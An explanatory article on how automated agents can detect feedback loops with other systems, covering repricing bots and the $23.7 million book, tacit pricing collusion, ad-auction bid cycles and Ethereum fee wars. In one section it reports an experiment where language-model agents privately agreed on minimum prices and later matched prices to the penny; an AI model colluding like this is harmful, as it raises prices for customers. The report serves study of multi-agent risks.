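# How an automated agent can recognize that it is in a feedback loop with another automated system

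## What a feedback loop between automated systems is

A feedback loop between automated systems exists when one program's output changes another program's behavior, and that change comes back to the first program as new input. Such loops form between pricing programs on online marketplaces, trading programs on exchanges, servers that retry failed requests, and AI agents working on the same files. Most are harmless, but some drive a price, a queue or an exchange of messages to a level that neither owner wanted. In those cases, an engineer who inspects either program alone may find nothing wrong with it.

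For example, in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) ran two control programs on a 5G test system with simulated radio. One program protected a group of users against delay by raising their share of the radio capacity when measured delay rose above 18 milliseconds. The other saved energy by lowering the cap on total capacity when the network used less than 72 percent of what was on offer. Spare capacity keeps delay down, but the energy program treats it as waste, so a correction by one program could trigger the other. The cap never moved when only the delay program ran, but when both ran, it moved by an average of 8.4 of the 51 resource blocks after the first 40 seconds. None of the four setups ran the energy program alone, so that program may have caused some of the movement by itself.

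Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that language models can have the same problem. When one model's output becomes another's input, small deviations can build up even if each model behaves acceptably by itself. The paper proposes a framework and leaves experiments to future work.

### Agents and coupling

In the broad sense used here, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them without a person approving each step. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) added a condition that is important for loops, which is that an agent's actions affect what it senses later. A thermostat meets this condition because the heat it switches on changes the temperature it reads next, whereas a payroll program's payslips normally don't affect its later input. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report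 for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) focus on agents built from language models but also count rule-based automation as a form of agent. Even simple programs can form a loop, as in the 5G experiment, where both programs followed fixed rules.

Two agents are coupled when each one's actions depend on the other's, even if they exchange no messages. The two network programs had no channel between them and affected each other only through the capacity they shared. Åström and Murray (2006), in their textbook on control engineering, define feedback as this kind of mutual influence between systems that change over time. They warn that ordinary reasoning from cause to effect becomes circular here because each system influences the other. An engineer has to analyze the pair as a whole.

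Two automated systems can fail together without being in a feedback loop. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a case in which two AI agents were working on the same server cluster. One was repairing services that ran a faulty software image. About two seconds before it repaired one of them, the other agent copied that service's image into a new test release. Both agents reported success, but the faulty image remained in the test release. The cause was bad timing, since neither agent had changed what it did in response to the other.

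### The smallest model

Two lines of arithmetic capture the core of a loop. Agent A sets a number x to a times y. Agent B then sets y to b times x. Let x and y stand for departures from some normal level, so that they can be negative. After one full trip around the loop, x has become ab times its old value. The product ab is the loop gain, the factor by which a disturbance is multiplied in one trip. Starting from a disturbance of 100, three values of the gain give these results:

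| Trips around the loop | Gain 0.8 | Gain 1.2 | Gain −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 120 | −120 |
| 2 | 64 | 144 | 144 |
| 3 | 51 | 173 | −173 |
| 10 | 11 | 619 | 619 |

With a gain of 0.8, the disturbance dies out. With a gain of 1.2 it grows without limit, and with a gain of −1.2 it grows while alternating between above and below normal. The threshold between dying out and growing is a gain with an absolute value of 1.

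The outcome depends on both agents' factors. Suppose A always sets x to 60 percent of y. A's owner could reasonably call this rule cautious, because it shrinks whatever comes in. But if B sets y to twice x, the gain is still 1.2, so both values grow each round.

In this bare model, delay mostly just makes each trip take longer. It does much more harm when an agent corrects the present value using an old reading, as many controllers do. Take a rule that removes 80 percent of the gap it last measured. With fresh readings, a gap of 100 falls to 20 and then to 4. With readings two rounds old, the same rule keeps subtracting after the gap has closed, so the gap overshoots to −156, swings back to 215 and then reaches −320. Åström and Murray describe the household version, in which a good thermostat turns the heater off slightly early because the heating system and the sensor both lag. Klein, Metzler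 and Bar-Yam (2005), in *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, traced swings in the use of shared computing resources to locally reasonable decisions based on late information.

Hard limits keep the values bounded but do not remove the feedback. With a ceiling of 500, the series at gain 1.2 reaches the ceiling on its ninth trip and stays there. With limits at 500 and −500, the series at −1.2 ends up alternating between them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sketch a proof that their two network programs must fall into a repeating cycle when the gain is above 1, readings are stale and there are limits on both sides. At their settings, the formula implies swings of at least four resource blocks. In the second of two load cycles, the cap moved in three of five runs, but by four blocks or more in only one. These measurements are evidence that the disturbance can recur, but weaker evidence for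 the endless cycle in the theory.

### Four forms a loop can take

People notice the loops that grow, because the numbers eventually become absurd. Two sellers' pricing programs, for example, raised the price of a biology textbook to $23.7 million. A runaway loop is one that keeps growing until a limit or something outside the loop stops it. The term also covers a loop that keeps consuming resources at a steady rate.

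Oscillation can be harder to spot, since the average may look normal. Ford (2012), in *Icebergs in the Clouds*, constructed an example in which a company runs a website on two rented servers and uses a program that shifts traffic toward the less busy one every minute. The servers' owner runs another program every minute that saves power by speeding up busy processors and slowing down idle ones. Each program is stable by itself. If their timing lines up, a slightly overloaded server loses traffic and gains speed in the same minute, which is twice the correction it needed. The server is then underloaded by more than it had been overloaded, so both programs respond more strongly. Soon all the traffic is moving back and forth between the two servers, and half the capacity is lost. Ford called the example "perhaps contrived" and had no recorded case of it.

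In a livelock, systems keep acting on each other without making progress. Oracle's tutorial for the Java programming language compares it to two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside to let each other pass, but always to the same side of the corridor. In a deadlock, by contrast, everyone is stuck waiting. Lyu and colleagues give an example with AI agents that is almost the two-line model. One agent must set x to half of y, the other must set y to half of x, and the system notifies each agent whenever the other's number changes. Every update makes the other agent's work out of date, so the run never ends. If either agent had gone first, it would have finished at once.

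The loop gain in that example is only one quarter, and the numbers shrink toward zero, but the work goes on forever. A low gain therefore doesn't prove that a loop is harmless, because the gain measures the size of a disturbance, not the effort the agents spend on it. A livelock also doesn't have to repeat itself, so a check for repeated states can miss it. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis on warehouse robots, points out that robots can go through one avoidance maneuver after another without ever returning to an earlier position.

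In the remaining form, the loop settles at a bad level instead of running away. If two sellers' programs each charge $10 plus 80 percent of the other's price, both prices settle at $50. At 90 percent, they settle at $100. The loop gain is below 1 in both cases (0.64 and 0.81), so any disturbance dies out and a price chart shows a flat line, yet customers pay twice as much in the second case. Real pricing software is more complicated, but there is evidence of a similar outcome. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and others on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36 percent after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, which had no explicit channel of communication. The owners gain from such high prices and customers bear the cost, so neither owner has much reason to look for a loop. Computer networks have a similar but much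 more noticeable problem called a metastable fault, an overload that persists after its original trigger has gone.

Other behaviors are possible besides these four. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also lists chaos and patterns that come and go, both known from dynamical systems theory.

### What an agent inside the loop can observe

An agent has access to its own rule, a log of its past actions and inputs, and whatever part of the other system's output reaches it. In the two-line model, agent A does not know b, but its log contains the series 100, 120, 144, in which each number is 1.2 times the one before. If nothing else is acting on y, the loop gain is 1.2.

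A can't identify a loop from the series alone, because a supplier who raised costs by 20 percent each round could produce the same series without one. To tell the two cases apart, A would need information it usually can't see, starting with the other system's rule. Ford observed that cloud companies treat such rules as trade secrets, while the standard methods for keeping interacting controllers stable assume an engineer who can describe all of them. The network programs in the 5G experiment had even less information, since neither could learn that the other existed.

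An agent's information about the other system can also be out of date. Lyu and colleagues note that a language-model agent keeps each value it reads in its working text and treats it as current until it reads the value again or is told that it has changed.

Ownership and the number of participants are often just as hard to determine. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. Several counterparties that seem independent may therefore belong to the same person.

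### Three questions to keep apart

The question *Is something responding to me?* is about coupling. The main rival explanation is a common cause, an outside event that changes both systems and makes them look coupled when they are not. In the 5G experiment, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang raised the traffic load partway through each run, which could have changed both programs' behavior even if neither had affected the other. Statistical tests can help to distinguish coupling from a common cause, and so can probes, which are small deliberate changes an agent makes to its own behavior to see whether the other system reacts.

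*Is the exchange making matters worse?* Two systems can be coupled without making matters worse. Whether an agent can tell depends on what it measures. The loop gain would reveal the growing price, and a count of finished tasks would reveal the livelock. Neither would reveal the harm in the petrol station case, which an agent can detect only by comparing prices with an estimate of what they would have been under competition.

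According to Reid and colleagues, an organization in an open setting cannot assume it knows even whether its agent is dealing with another automated system. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of AI agents under deliberate stress, describes a case in which an owner got this wrong. Two agents seemed to be stuck replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one of them down. The owner later learned that a person had been stepping in every few messages to prompt them to write more. The messages and their cost were real, but the loop ran through a person, and talking to that person might have ended it. Whether the other party is a program mostly affects the choice of remedy, since a person may respond to an explanation but a fixed pricing rule will respond only to a price.

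Most feedback is useful, or at least harmless. It lets a system hold steady when conditions change or when its parts are imprecise. The body uses two hormones with opposite effects to hold blood sugar near 90 milligrams per 100 milliliters. Åström and Murray call the Internet probably the largest feedback control system ever built. An agent that treated every loop it found as harmful and withdrew would raise false alarms and lose the stability that useful loops provide.

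Damping a troublesome loop can still make some results worse. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang added a gatekeeper that blocked changes that were infeasible, too small, or too soon after the last one. Movement of the cap fell from 8.4 blocks to 0.4, and users outside the protected group almost always got the throughput they needed, whereas before they had been short of it 40 percent of the time. But the protected users missed their delay target in 92.9 percent of measurements, compared with 84.5 percent without the gatekeeper. Noise in the simulated radio caused most of those misses and pushed the rate above 80 percent in every setup. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang could not fully explain the rest.

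## Repricing programs and the $23.7 million book

The book that reached $23.7 million was *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 textbook on how fruit flies develop. In April 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy a copy. The book was out of print. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that the site listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

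The sellers of the new copies were profnath and bordeebook. Both looked like real businesses, with thousands of customer ratings from the past year. Eisen suspected a joke at first, but the next day both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million and were less than $5,000 apart. By that evening bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. Eisen noticed that this was 1.270589 times profnath's price, the same ratio as the day before.

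Eisen kept watching and worked out the other half of the pattern. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Several hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The table applies these two multipliers to the first pair of prices. Bordeebook's opening price of $2,198,177.95 comes from Wired's *How A Book About Flies Came To Be Priced $24 Million* (2011).

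| Cycle | profnath ($ million) | bordeebook ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 2.79 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 3.54 |
| 4 | 4.48 | 5.69 |
| 6 | 7.21 | 9.16 |
| 8 | 11.59 | 14.73 |
| 10 | 18.65 | 23.70 |

The calculation matches the price Eisen saw on the second evening to within a dollar, and the peak of $23,698,655.93 to within $100. The number of cycles also fits the period Eisen watched, which was April 8 to April 18 according to a CNN report quoted in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011).

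On April 19, profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Soon afterwards bordeebook's fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's. Eisen took this to mean that somebody had finally noticed. Only profnath had made a change, and bordeebook's price fell because its rule still followed profnath's price. A single price cut would not have fixed the problem for long, because if both rules had kept running, bordeebook's price would have risen from $134.97 to more than $1 million again in 38 cycles. Eisen's account stops at the drop, so it is unclear whether profnath changed its rule or only its price.

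### Two sensible rules

Eisen could only guess at the sellers' reasons. Of the two rules, profnath's was easier to explain. A seller who has the book in stock wants to have the lowest price, but only by a little, as when a shop charges $9.98 because its neighbor charges $10.00.

Bordeebook's practice of always charging more was harder to explain. Some buyers might have paid extra for a seller with so many good ratings. Eisen thought it more likely that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one. Its price would then have to cover that purchase and leave a profit.

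If this guess is right, bordeebook's program treated profnath's price as a cost. That would have worked if profnath had based its price on what it paid for the book. But profnath set its price 0.17 percent below bordeebook's, so bordeebook was adding a 27 percent markup to its own price every day.

Each full trip around the loop multiplies prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268 (the loop gain). At that rate prices double roughly every three cycles and rise a thousandfold in about 29. Because profnath undercut by so little, any markup above 0.17 percent would have made prices grow. At the actual markup, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21 percent to stop the growth.

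Nobody recorded how the price began to climb. If it started at about $135 and the programs ran one cycle a day under the same rules, it had been rising for about 41 days before Eisen's laboratory came across it.

### What either program could have found in its own log

Each program had to read the other's price to set its own, so logging both prices would have taken almost no extra work. Day after day, profnath's log would have had bordeebook's latest price at 1.270589 times profnath's last price, while bordeebook's log would have had profnath's latest price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's last price. Either program could also have divided its new price by its previous one and found the same 26.8 percent growth each time. Ordinary changes in demand or supply rarely produce ratios that repeat to four digits.

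A few days of such data would have been strong grounds for suspicion, but not proof. If bordeebook had been raising its price by 26.8 percent a day independently of profnath, profnath's log would have looked the same. Profnath could have tested this by skipping one update. Under the rules Eisen inferred, bordeebook would then have kept its price unchanged, whereas a seller raising prices independently would have raised its price again.

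However, the programs could have stopped the loop without identifying it. Eisen remarked that neither had a built-in sanity check on its prices. The next table compares three simple checks, assuming that bordeebook's price starts at $134.97 and follows the 2011 rules. The thresholds are only examples.

| Check | Cycles until it triggers | bordeebook's price by then |
|---|---|---|
| Same growth ratio three times in a row | 3 | $275 |
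| More than ten times the cheapest used copy | 5 | $443 |
| Fixed ceiling of $1,000 | 9 | $1,147 |

The ratio check triggers first because it can detect a loop before prices become absurd. It is also the most prone to error. A planned 10 percent weekly discount produces equal ratios without any loop, and a third seller joining the loop could make the ratios irregular while prices still climbed. The check must also ignore a ratio of exactly 1, or it would trigger on every unchanged price.

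The two new prices had lost any connection to the market, so comparing them with the prices of used copies brings in useful outside information. The comparison works only while the used prices are independent. If the sellers of used copies had also set their prices as a percentage of the new ones, the used prices would have risen too.

A price ceiling is the slowest of the three at these settings, but it works regardless of what is pushing the price up and requires no inference. A $300 ceiling would have triggered after four cycles. However, somebody has to choose a sensible limit for every product, and a seller with thousands of rare books may not know what each one is worth.

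### Detecting repricing programs from outside

Eisen found this pair by chance and thought there must be others. To study how common such programs were, Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, collected about four months of data on 1,641 best-selling products. Every 25 minutes, their software recorded the prices of up to 20 sellers, and sometimes more, for each product.

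They had no list of which sellers used software, so they looked for sellers whose prices followed a target. For each seller and product, they compared the seller's price over time with the lowest competing price, the second-lowest and Amazon's own. They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when ranking the observations by either price gives the same order. They counted a seller as a likely user of software if the correlation was at least 0.7, was unlikely to be due to chance, and was based on at least 20 price changes.

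This test picked out 543 sellers, who were 2.4 percent of all sellers in the data but 38 percent of those who had changed the price of any one product at least 20 times. Lowering the minimum from 20 price changes to 10 raised the count to 918, so the total depends heavily on the cutoff. Chen and colleagues had no list of known users, so they could not measure how many of the 543 were false alarms or how many users they had missed.

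The method is likely to miss sellers who update rarely and programs that respond to stock or sales instead of competitors' prices. It would also have been slow to catch the 2011 booksellers. At one change a day, each would have needed 20 days to qualify, and by then the price would have risen about 116-fold. The study covered only best-sellers, so it would not have included an obscure out-of-print book.

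The test has a more basic limitation for an agent trying to recognize a loop, which is that it shows that one seller follows a price but not whether anyone follows that seller in return. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the changes. Two prices that climb by a cent a day score as high as two that climb by 27 percent, so the score doesn't measure the loop gain.

Chen and colleagues found another problem when they checked a smaller sample every minute. About 40 percent of apparent price changes came within a minute of the previous one, and old prices sometimes reappeared briefly. The likely cause was that Amazon's servers could take up to 15 minutes to all show a new price. A program that reads prices too often could mistake these false changes for a rival's rapid response.

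The study also makes bordeebook's rule look less strange. Some sellers who followed Amazon's price stayed 15 to 30 percent above it, perhaps to cover Amazon's commission. Amazon itself sometimes priced slightly above the cheapest competitor. Yet Chen and colleagues saw no price rise to an absurd level. Markups over a competitor's price are evidently common and usually harmless. A popular product has many sellers, and a program that follows the lowest price will follow whichever seller is cheapest, so two sellers can't easily drive each other's prices up. Only two new copies of *The Making of a Fly* were for sale, so there was no third seller of new copies to hold the prices down.

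### Prices that fall and jump back

Most repricing programs undercut instead of adding a markup, so a loop between two of them drives prices down. If each undercuts the other by 1 percent, the loop gain is about 0.98, and a price of $20 falls to $12 in 26 cycles. Sellers usually set a minimum price for this reason, and the price war ends when one program reaches its minimum.

To avoid that outcome, companies that sell repricing software designed their programs to undercut for a while and then raise the price sharply, hoping that competitors' programs would raise theirs too. The industry calls this resetting. In the example, a program that jumps back to $20 whenever the price reaches $12 would produce a sawtooth pattern with an average of about $16. Economists have seen similar patterns in petrol prices and call them Edgeworth cycles.

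*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* measured both effects in data from online sellers. Firms that started using repricing tools cut their prices by 16.93 percent, and market prices fell by 9.67 percent. But when a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4 percent.

The study's economic model suggests that the average price over a cycle equals the price a monopolist would charge, and that cycling could become much more common if the available tools stay the same. The study found that cycling was still relatively rare, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool.

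A program inside such a cycle could recognize it from the repeated price jumps. A price ceiling would not catch the cycle, because each jump goes to a maximum that the seller chose in advance. A check for steady growth would also miss it, because most of the changes are small cuts. The seller may not want to stop the cycle anyway, since the jumps are meant to bring prices back up.

### Matching to the penny

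Prices can also stay high without visibly moving. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that programs that learn by trial and error have reached such prices in several experiments.

The clearest field evidence comes from the German petrol stations whose margins rose after they adopted pricing software. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) found no effect at first and high margins only later, and inferred that the programs had learned to collude over time. A check soon after installation would have found nothing wrong.

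Language models seem to need much less time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a game in which three to eight AI agents each set a price for their goods. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. The game followed the mathematician Joseph Bertrand's model of competition, in which buyers go to the cheapest seller. In the simplest version of the model, sellers with identical goods and costs undercut each other until the price is close to cost.

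The agents colluded when they could exchange private messages. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide the market. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed every price.

Anthropic describes both results as collusion. The first is easy to recognize because the agents wrote down their agreement. The second is harder to judge because perfect competition would also produce equal prices. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing how far the prices were above wholesale, and Anthropic doesn't report that figure.

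The agents may also have matched prices partly because they were so alike. Anthropic reports the game as an example of conformity, and in another of its experiments 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a code branch. Copies of one model that see the same costs and the same board could settle on the same price without reacting to each other, which would be a common cause rather than a feedback loop. Replacing some of the agents with different models, or changing one agent's price and watching the rest, would help distinguish the two explanations. Anthropic expects agents in real markets to vary more than those in its experiments.

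### Project Nessie

A company that discovers such a loop can also exploit it. Eisen and his colleagues could predict the two booksellers' next prices to five digits, and had started to think about how someone might take advantage of the sellers. The US Federal Trade Commission alleges in its antitrust case against Amazon that the company did something similar on a large scale with a pricing program code-named Project Nessie.

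According to the complaint, as quoted by Insurance Journal (2023), Amazon began testing in 2010 whether other online retailers tracked its prices. Its program then allegedly identified products for which it predicted competitors would follow a price increase, and Amazon raised those prices and kept them high if other stores followed.

The FTC's complaint (2023) cites Amazon's own calculation that Nessie earned more than $1 billion in extra profit from 2016 through 2018. It alleges that Amazon switched the program on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, pausing it during the holiday season and the Prime Day sale, when media attention was greatest. In January 2017, after one pause, Amazon allegedly ran Nessie on twice as many products as before to recover the lost profit. The FTC attributes the final pause in 2019 to pressure from regulators and says that Amazon could restart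 the program at any time. It also quotes a senior executive asking in January 2022 about turning on "our old friend Nessie" again.

Amazon disputes this account. Its spokesman Tim Doyle said the FTC had grossly mischaracterized an old tool (Hadero, 2023, *Amazon collected $1 billion in extra profits using algorithm*). Doyle said Amazon had used the tool to stop its price matching from creating cases where "prices became so low that they were unsustainable". He said it ran for a few years on some products, did not work as intended, and was scrapped.

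By Amazon's account, Nessie curbed a downward price loop, while the FTC says it used other retailers' price matching to push prices up. Raising a price and waiting for others to follow could serve either purpose. The price before the increase would help distinguish the two accounts, and the FTC alleges that Amazon was already selling the products at a profit.

No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Judge John Chun had allowed the FTC's case to proceed but dismissed some claims by the states that had joined it. In March 2025, according to Law360, the court permanently dismissed claims by New Jersey and Pennsylvania over a "price hike project", which appears to be Nessie. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that both sides filed their final pretrial answers on November 25, 2026, and replies are due on December 23. The non-jury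 trial is set for March 29, 2027, in Seattle. That date may move, as Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether delays in a separate California case should push it back.

### Why growth alarms miss these loops

An alarm based on price growth would have detected the booksellers' loop within days, but it would probably miss the later cases. Suppose a retailer that pays $8 for a product raises its price from $10 to $11, and its competitors' programs match the new price. The successive growth ratios in the retailer's log are 1.1, 1 and 1, so the ratio check never triggers. A price ceiling of $20 doesn't trigger either, even though the profit on each sale has risen by half, from $2 to $3.

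Comparing the price with competitors' prices makes the problem worse, because those have moved too. If all of them charge $11, then $11 looks normal. In the book case, the used copies were a useful guide only because their prices were outside the loop.

An agent could compare the price with its costs instead. In Anthropic's game, each agent could know that everyone paid the same wholesale price, so a price that stayed well above it despite several competitors would have been a warning sign. The comparison is less reliable in a real market, where a high margin may cover rent, advertising or the risk of unsold stock, and competitors' costs are usually secret.

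Pricing software is not a reliable sign of harm either. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) found that the link between software use and prices was less positive when shoppers needed more effort to compare products. An agent that assumed every stable, matched price was collusive would therefore raise many false alarms, while one that watched only for rising prices would miss the collusion that did occur.

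## Bidding wars between bots

When bidding programs react to each other, the loop can raise the price their owners pay. An early example comes from search engines, which auction the ad positions next to their results. Each search word or phrase has its own auction, and the highest bidder's ad goes at the top. Overture, a search-ad company that Yahoo acquired in 2003, generally ran first-price auctions, in which an advertiser paid its full bid each time somebody clicked on its ad.

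### One cycle, cent by cent

Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, show how this rule kept bids moving. In their example, a click is worth $0.60 to advertiser A and $0.80 to advertiser B, and the lowest allowed bid is $0.05. If each raises by one cent at a time, a cycle looks like this:

| Move | A's bid | B's bid | Top ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0.05 | $0.06 | B |
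| A raises | $0.07 | $0.06 | A |
| B raises | $0.07 | $0.08 | B |
| 52 raises later | $0.59 | $0.60 | B |
| A drops to the minimum | $0.05 | $0.60 | B |
| B follows | $0.05 | $0.06 | B |

When B reaches $0.60, A can't take the top position back without paying more than a click is worth, so it settles for second place and drops its bid to the minimum. B is then paying 54 cents a click more than it needs to and cuts its bid to $0.06. A can now take the top position for $0.07, and the bids start climbing again.

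B's cut makes sense only because of the first-price rule. If B's payment had depended on A's bid, B would have saved nothing by lowering its own. Zhang and Feng (2011), in *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising*, add that advertisers could lower as well as raise their bids, and that these auctions never closed.

Some Overture advertisers apparently used an "autobid" program to set their bids. The advertiser set a maximum, and the program raised the bid in one-cent steps to get the best position within that limit. It also lowered the bid whenever a smaller one would hold the same position. When two or more advertisers used such programs on the same phrase, their bids rose slowly and dropped suddenly in a repeating sawtooth pattern, the inverse of the sellers' price cycles. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this pattern for most phrases and most of the time in data from June 2002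 to June 2003.

The growth ratio that revealed the booksellers' feedback loop is a poor guide here. Each program bids one cent more than the other, so the loop gain is exactly 1 and bids rise only because of the added cent. The ratio between successive bids falls from 1.17 at the bottom of the cycle to 1.02 at the top, while the difference stays at one cent.

The cycle can cost the search engine money too. With a single ad position in this example, Overture would average about 33 cents a click, compared with 60 cents if B paid A's valuation. The real losses are less clear. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what 1,000 leading phrases would have earned in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which charges each advertiser for the value its presence takes away from the others. This removes the incentive to bid less than a click is worth. Revenue would have been 7 percent higher for phrases with at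 least ten bidders, but 34 percent lower across all phrases. These estimates are low because they treat an advertiser's highest bid in a week as its full valuation.

### Cycles after the rule changed

Google and Yahoo later used rules based on the second-price auction, in which an advertiser pays roughly the next bid below its own. Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the top ad for ten phrases on both sites about every seven minutes in March and April 2005. The median time before a different ad took first place was 14 minutes, and the value of a click is unlikely to change that often. But they could see only the rankings, not the bids, so they could not rule out a technical cause.

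Zhang and Feng studied bids for one phrase on the Chinese search engine Baidu, which used a second-price rule in 2009. They fitted a statistical model that sorted the bids into climbs and drops. A typical climb lasted about seven bids before a single drop, and a cycle took about eight hours. For one phrase on Overture in 2002, climbs lasted about 17 bids and a cycle took 29 hours.

One proposed explanation for the cycles is a tactic called bid jamming. Suppose the leader bids $5 and the advertiser in second place bids $3. If the second advertiser raises its bid to $4.99, it pays no more than before, but the leader pays almost $2 more per click. If the top position isn't worth that much to the leader, it drops its bid to the minimum and the climb restarts. This explanation assumes that advertisers like to raise a rival's costs when doing so is free. The data cover only one phrase per site,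 so they can't show how common the cycles were, but the Baidu data are evidence that a second-price rule alone doesn't end them.

### Racing for the front of an Ethereum block

Bots on Ethereum competed to have their transactions processed first. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together. In 2018, computers called miners raced to add the next batch of transactions, or block, and one succeeded about every 15 seconds. The winning miner decided the order of transactions in its block and normally put those offering the highest fees first.

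In *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues studied bots that exploited price differences on exchanges for digital tokens. On November 15, 2018, somebody offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably by mistake. A bot could buy the token at the normal price and sell it to that person within one transaction, for a gain of 0.79 ether (Ethereum's currency), or about $267. Only the first bot transaction in the block would succeed, so the bots bid to have theirs placed first.

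Each bot could read its rival's offer because a transaction passes from computer to computer before a miner includes it in a block. A bot raised its own offer by resending its transaction with the same serial number and a higher gas price, the fee per unit of computation. The most widely used Ethereum software passed on a replacement only if its gas price was at least 12.5 percent above the bot's previous one. The table gives some of the bids in gwei, or billionths of an ether.

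| Seconds | Bot 1 | Bot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 25.10 | |
| 1.593 | | 25.00 |
| 1.624 | | 28.75 |
| 1.679 | 28.81 | |
| 4.949 | 134.02 (won) | |
| 5.599 | | 133.76 (lost) |
| 13.383 | 5,834.77 | |
| 13.416 | 7,716.48 | |
| 13.462 | | 7,701.08 |
| 13.759 | | 8,856.24 |

Bot 1 won and paid a fee of $5.13. Bot 2's transaction failed, but the miner still put it in the block because failed transactions also carry a fee. A failed transaction stops early and uses less computation, so bot 2 paid only about $1.50.

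According to Daian and colleagues, the miner had probably settled the contents of the block by about the fifth second. Neither bot had this information, and they kept bidding for almost nine more seconds. By the end, bot 1 was offering more than the prize was worth. Its bid of 7,716 gwei comes to a fee of 0.87 ether at the amount of computation the winning transaction used.

Daian and colleagues collected nine months of such bids using six monitoring computers around the world. Most contests were between two bots. Each bot typically made no more than ten raises early on, but later contests had more raises, and the bots' average delays became shorter. Raises converged on two sizes, 12.5 and 15 percent. Some contests left no profit, but on average the winner kept most of the revenue, so few contests went as far as this one.

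### Why the next raise looks worthwhile

Bot 1's offer of 0.87 ether for a prize of 0.79 wasn't necessarily a programming error, because losing bidders also have to pay, and bidding more than the prize is worth can cost less than losing. If bot 1 had lost at its previous offer of 5,835 gwei, and its failed transaction had used as much computation as bot 2's, it would have owed about 0.20 ether. Winning at 7,716 gwei would have cost it 0.08 ether after counting the prize.

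Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, described the simplest form of this trap. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) explains why players keep bidding. A player who has bid 20 cents against a rival's 25 loses 20 cents by quitting, but could gain 70 cents by winning with a bid of 30. A player who has bid 95 cents against a rival's dollar loses 95 cents by quitting, but only 5 cents by winning at $1.05. Shubik, who ran the game at parties, wrote that the two players often paid three to five dollars in total.

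The bidding has no natural stopping point. Let p be the player's estimate of the chance that the rival will quit after the next raise. Raising from 20 to 30 cents adds 10 cents to what the player owes and wins a dollar with probability p, so it beats quitting if p is above 10 percent. Raising from 95 cents to $1.05 also adds 10 cents, so the threshold is the same. The player owes the amount already bid either way, so this sunk cost doesn't affect the comparison. A player who always puts p at 20 percent will therefore never choose to quit.

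The error is in the estimate of p, the chance that the rival will quit, and an agent can correct it from its own log. Suppose the agent starts by treating every value of p as equally likely. After the rival has answered nine raises, the standard estimate (Laplace's rule of succession) is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, and another raise is no longer worthwhile. But this assumes that p stays constant. A rival near the end of its budget is more likely to quit, which gives each player a reason to raise once more.

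Another warning sign, from game theory, is a round in which both bidders continue. *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting* (2012) examines pairs of strategies that neither player would want to change at any point in a version of the dollar auction. In every such pair, one player always stops and the other always continues, so once both have continued for a round, each knows that they are not playing such a pair. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, analyze Shubik's original rules and find no equilibrium in which the auctioneer earns more than the value of the prize on average. If a dollar regularly sells for three dollars, at least one bidder is probably misjudging the other.

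A spending limit that the owner sets beforehand avoids the need to estimate p. The owner has no sunk costs before the first bid, so they can compare the prize with the full cost of winning it. A bidder that must stop at 50 cents can lose at most 50 cents, but one that decides again before every raise has no fixed limit on its losses.

Such a limit often fails for people because they can ignore it. IESE Insight, a business-school publication, reports on experiments in which Hafenbrädl and Woike had people play a dollar auction. Setting an exit point in advance wasn't enough to protect them, but having been through a similar escalation before did help. Software can enforce a limit more strictly if the bidding program can't change it.

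The limit also has to cover the right quantity, because a cap on the price of each click does not cap the number of cycles or the total bill. Overture's autobidders stayed within their maximum bids, but the bidding war restarted from the bottom each time one of them reached its maximum.

### Restraint backed by a threat

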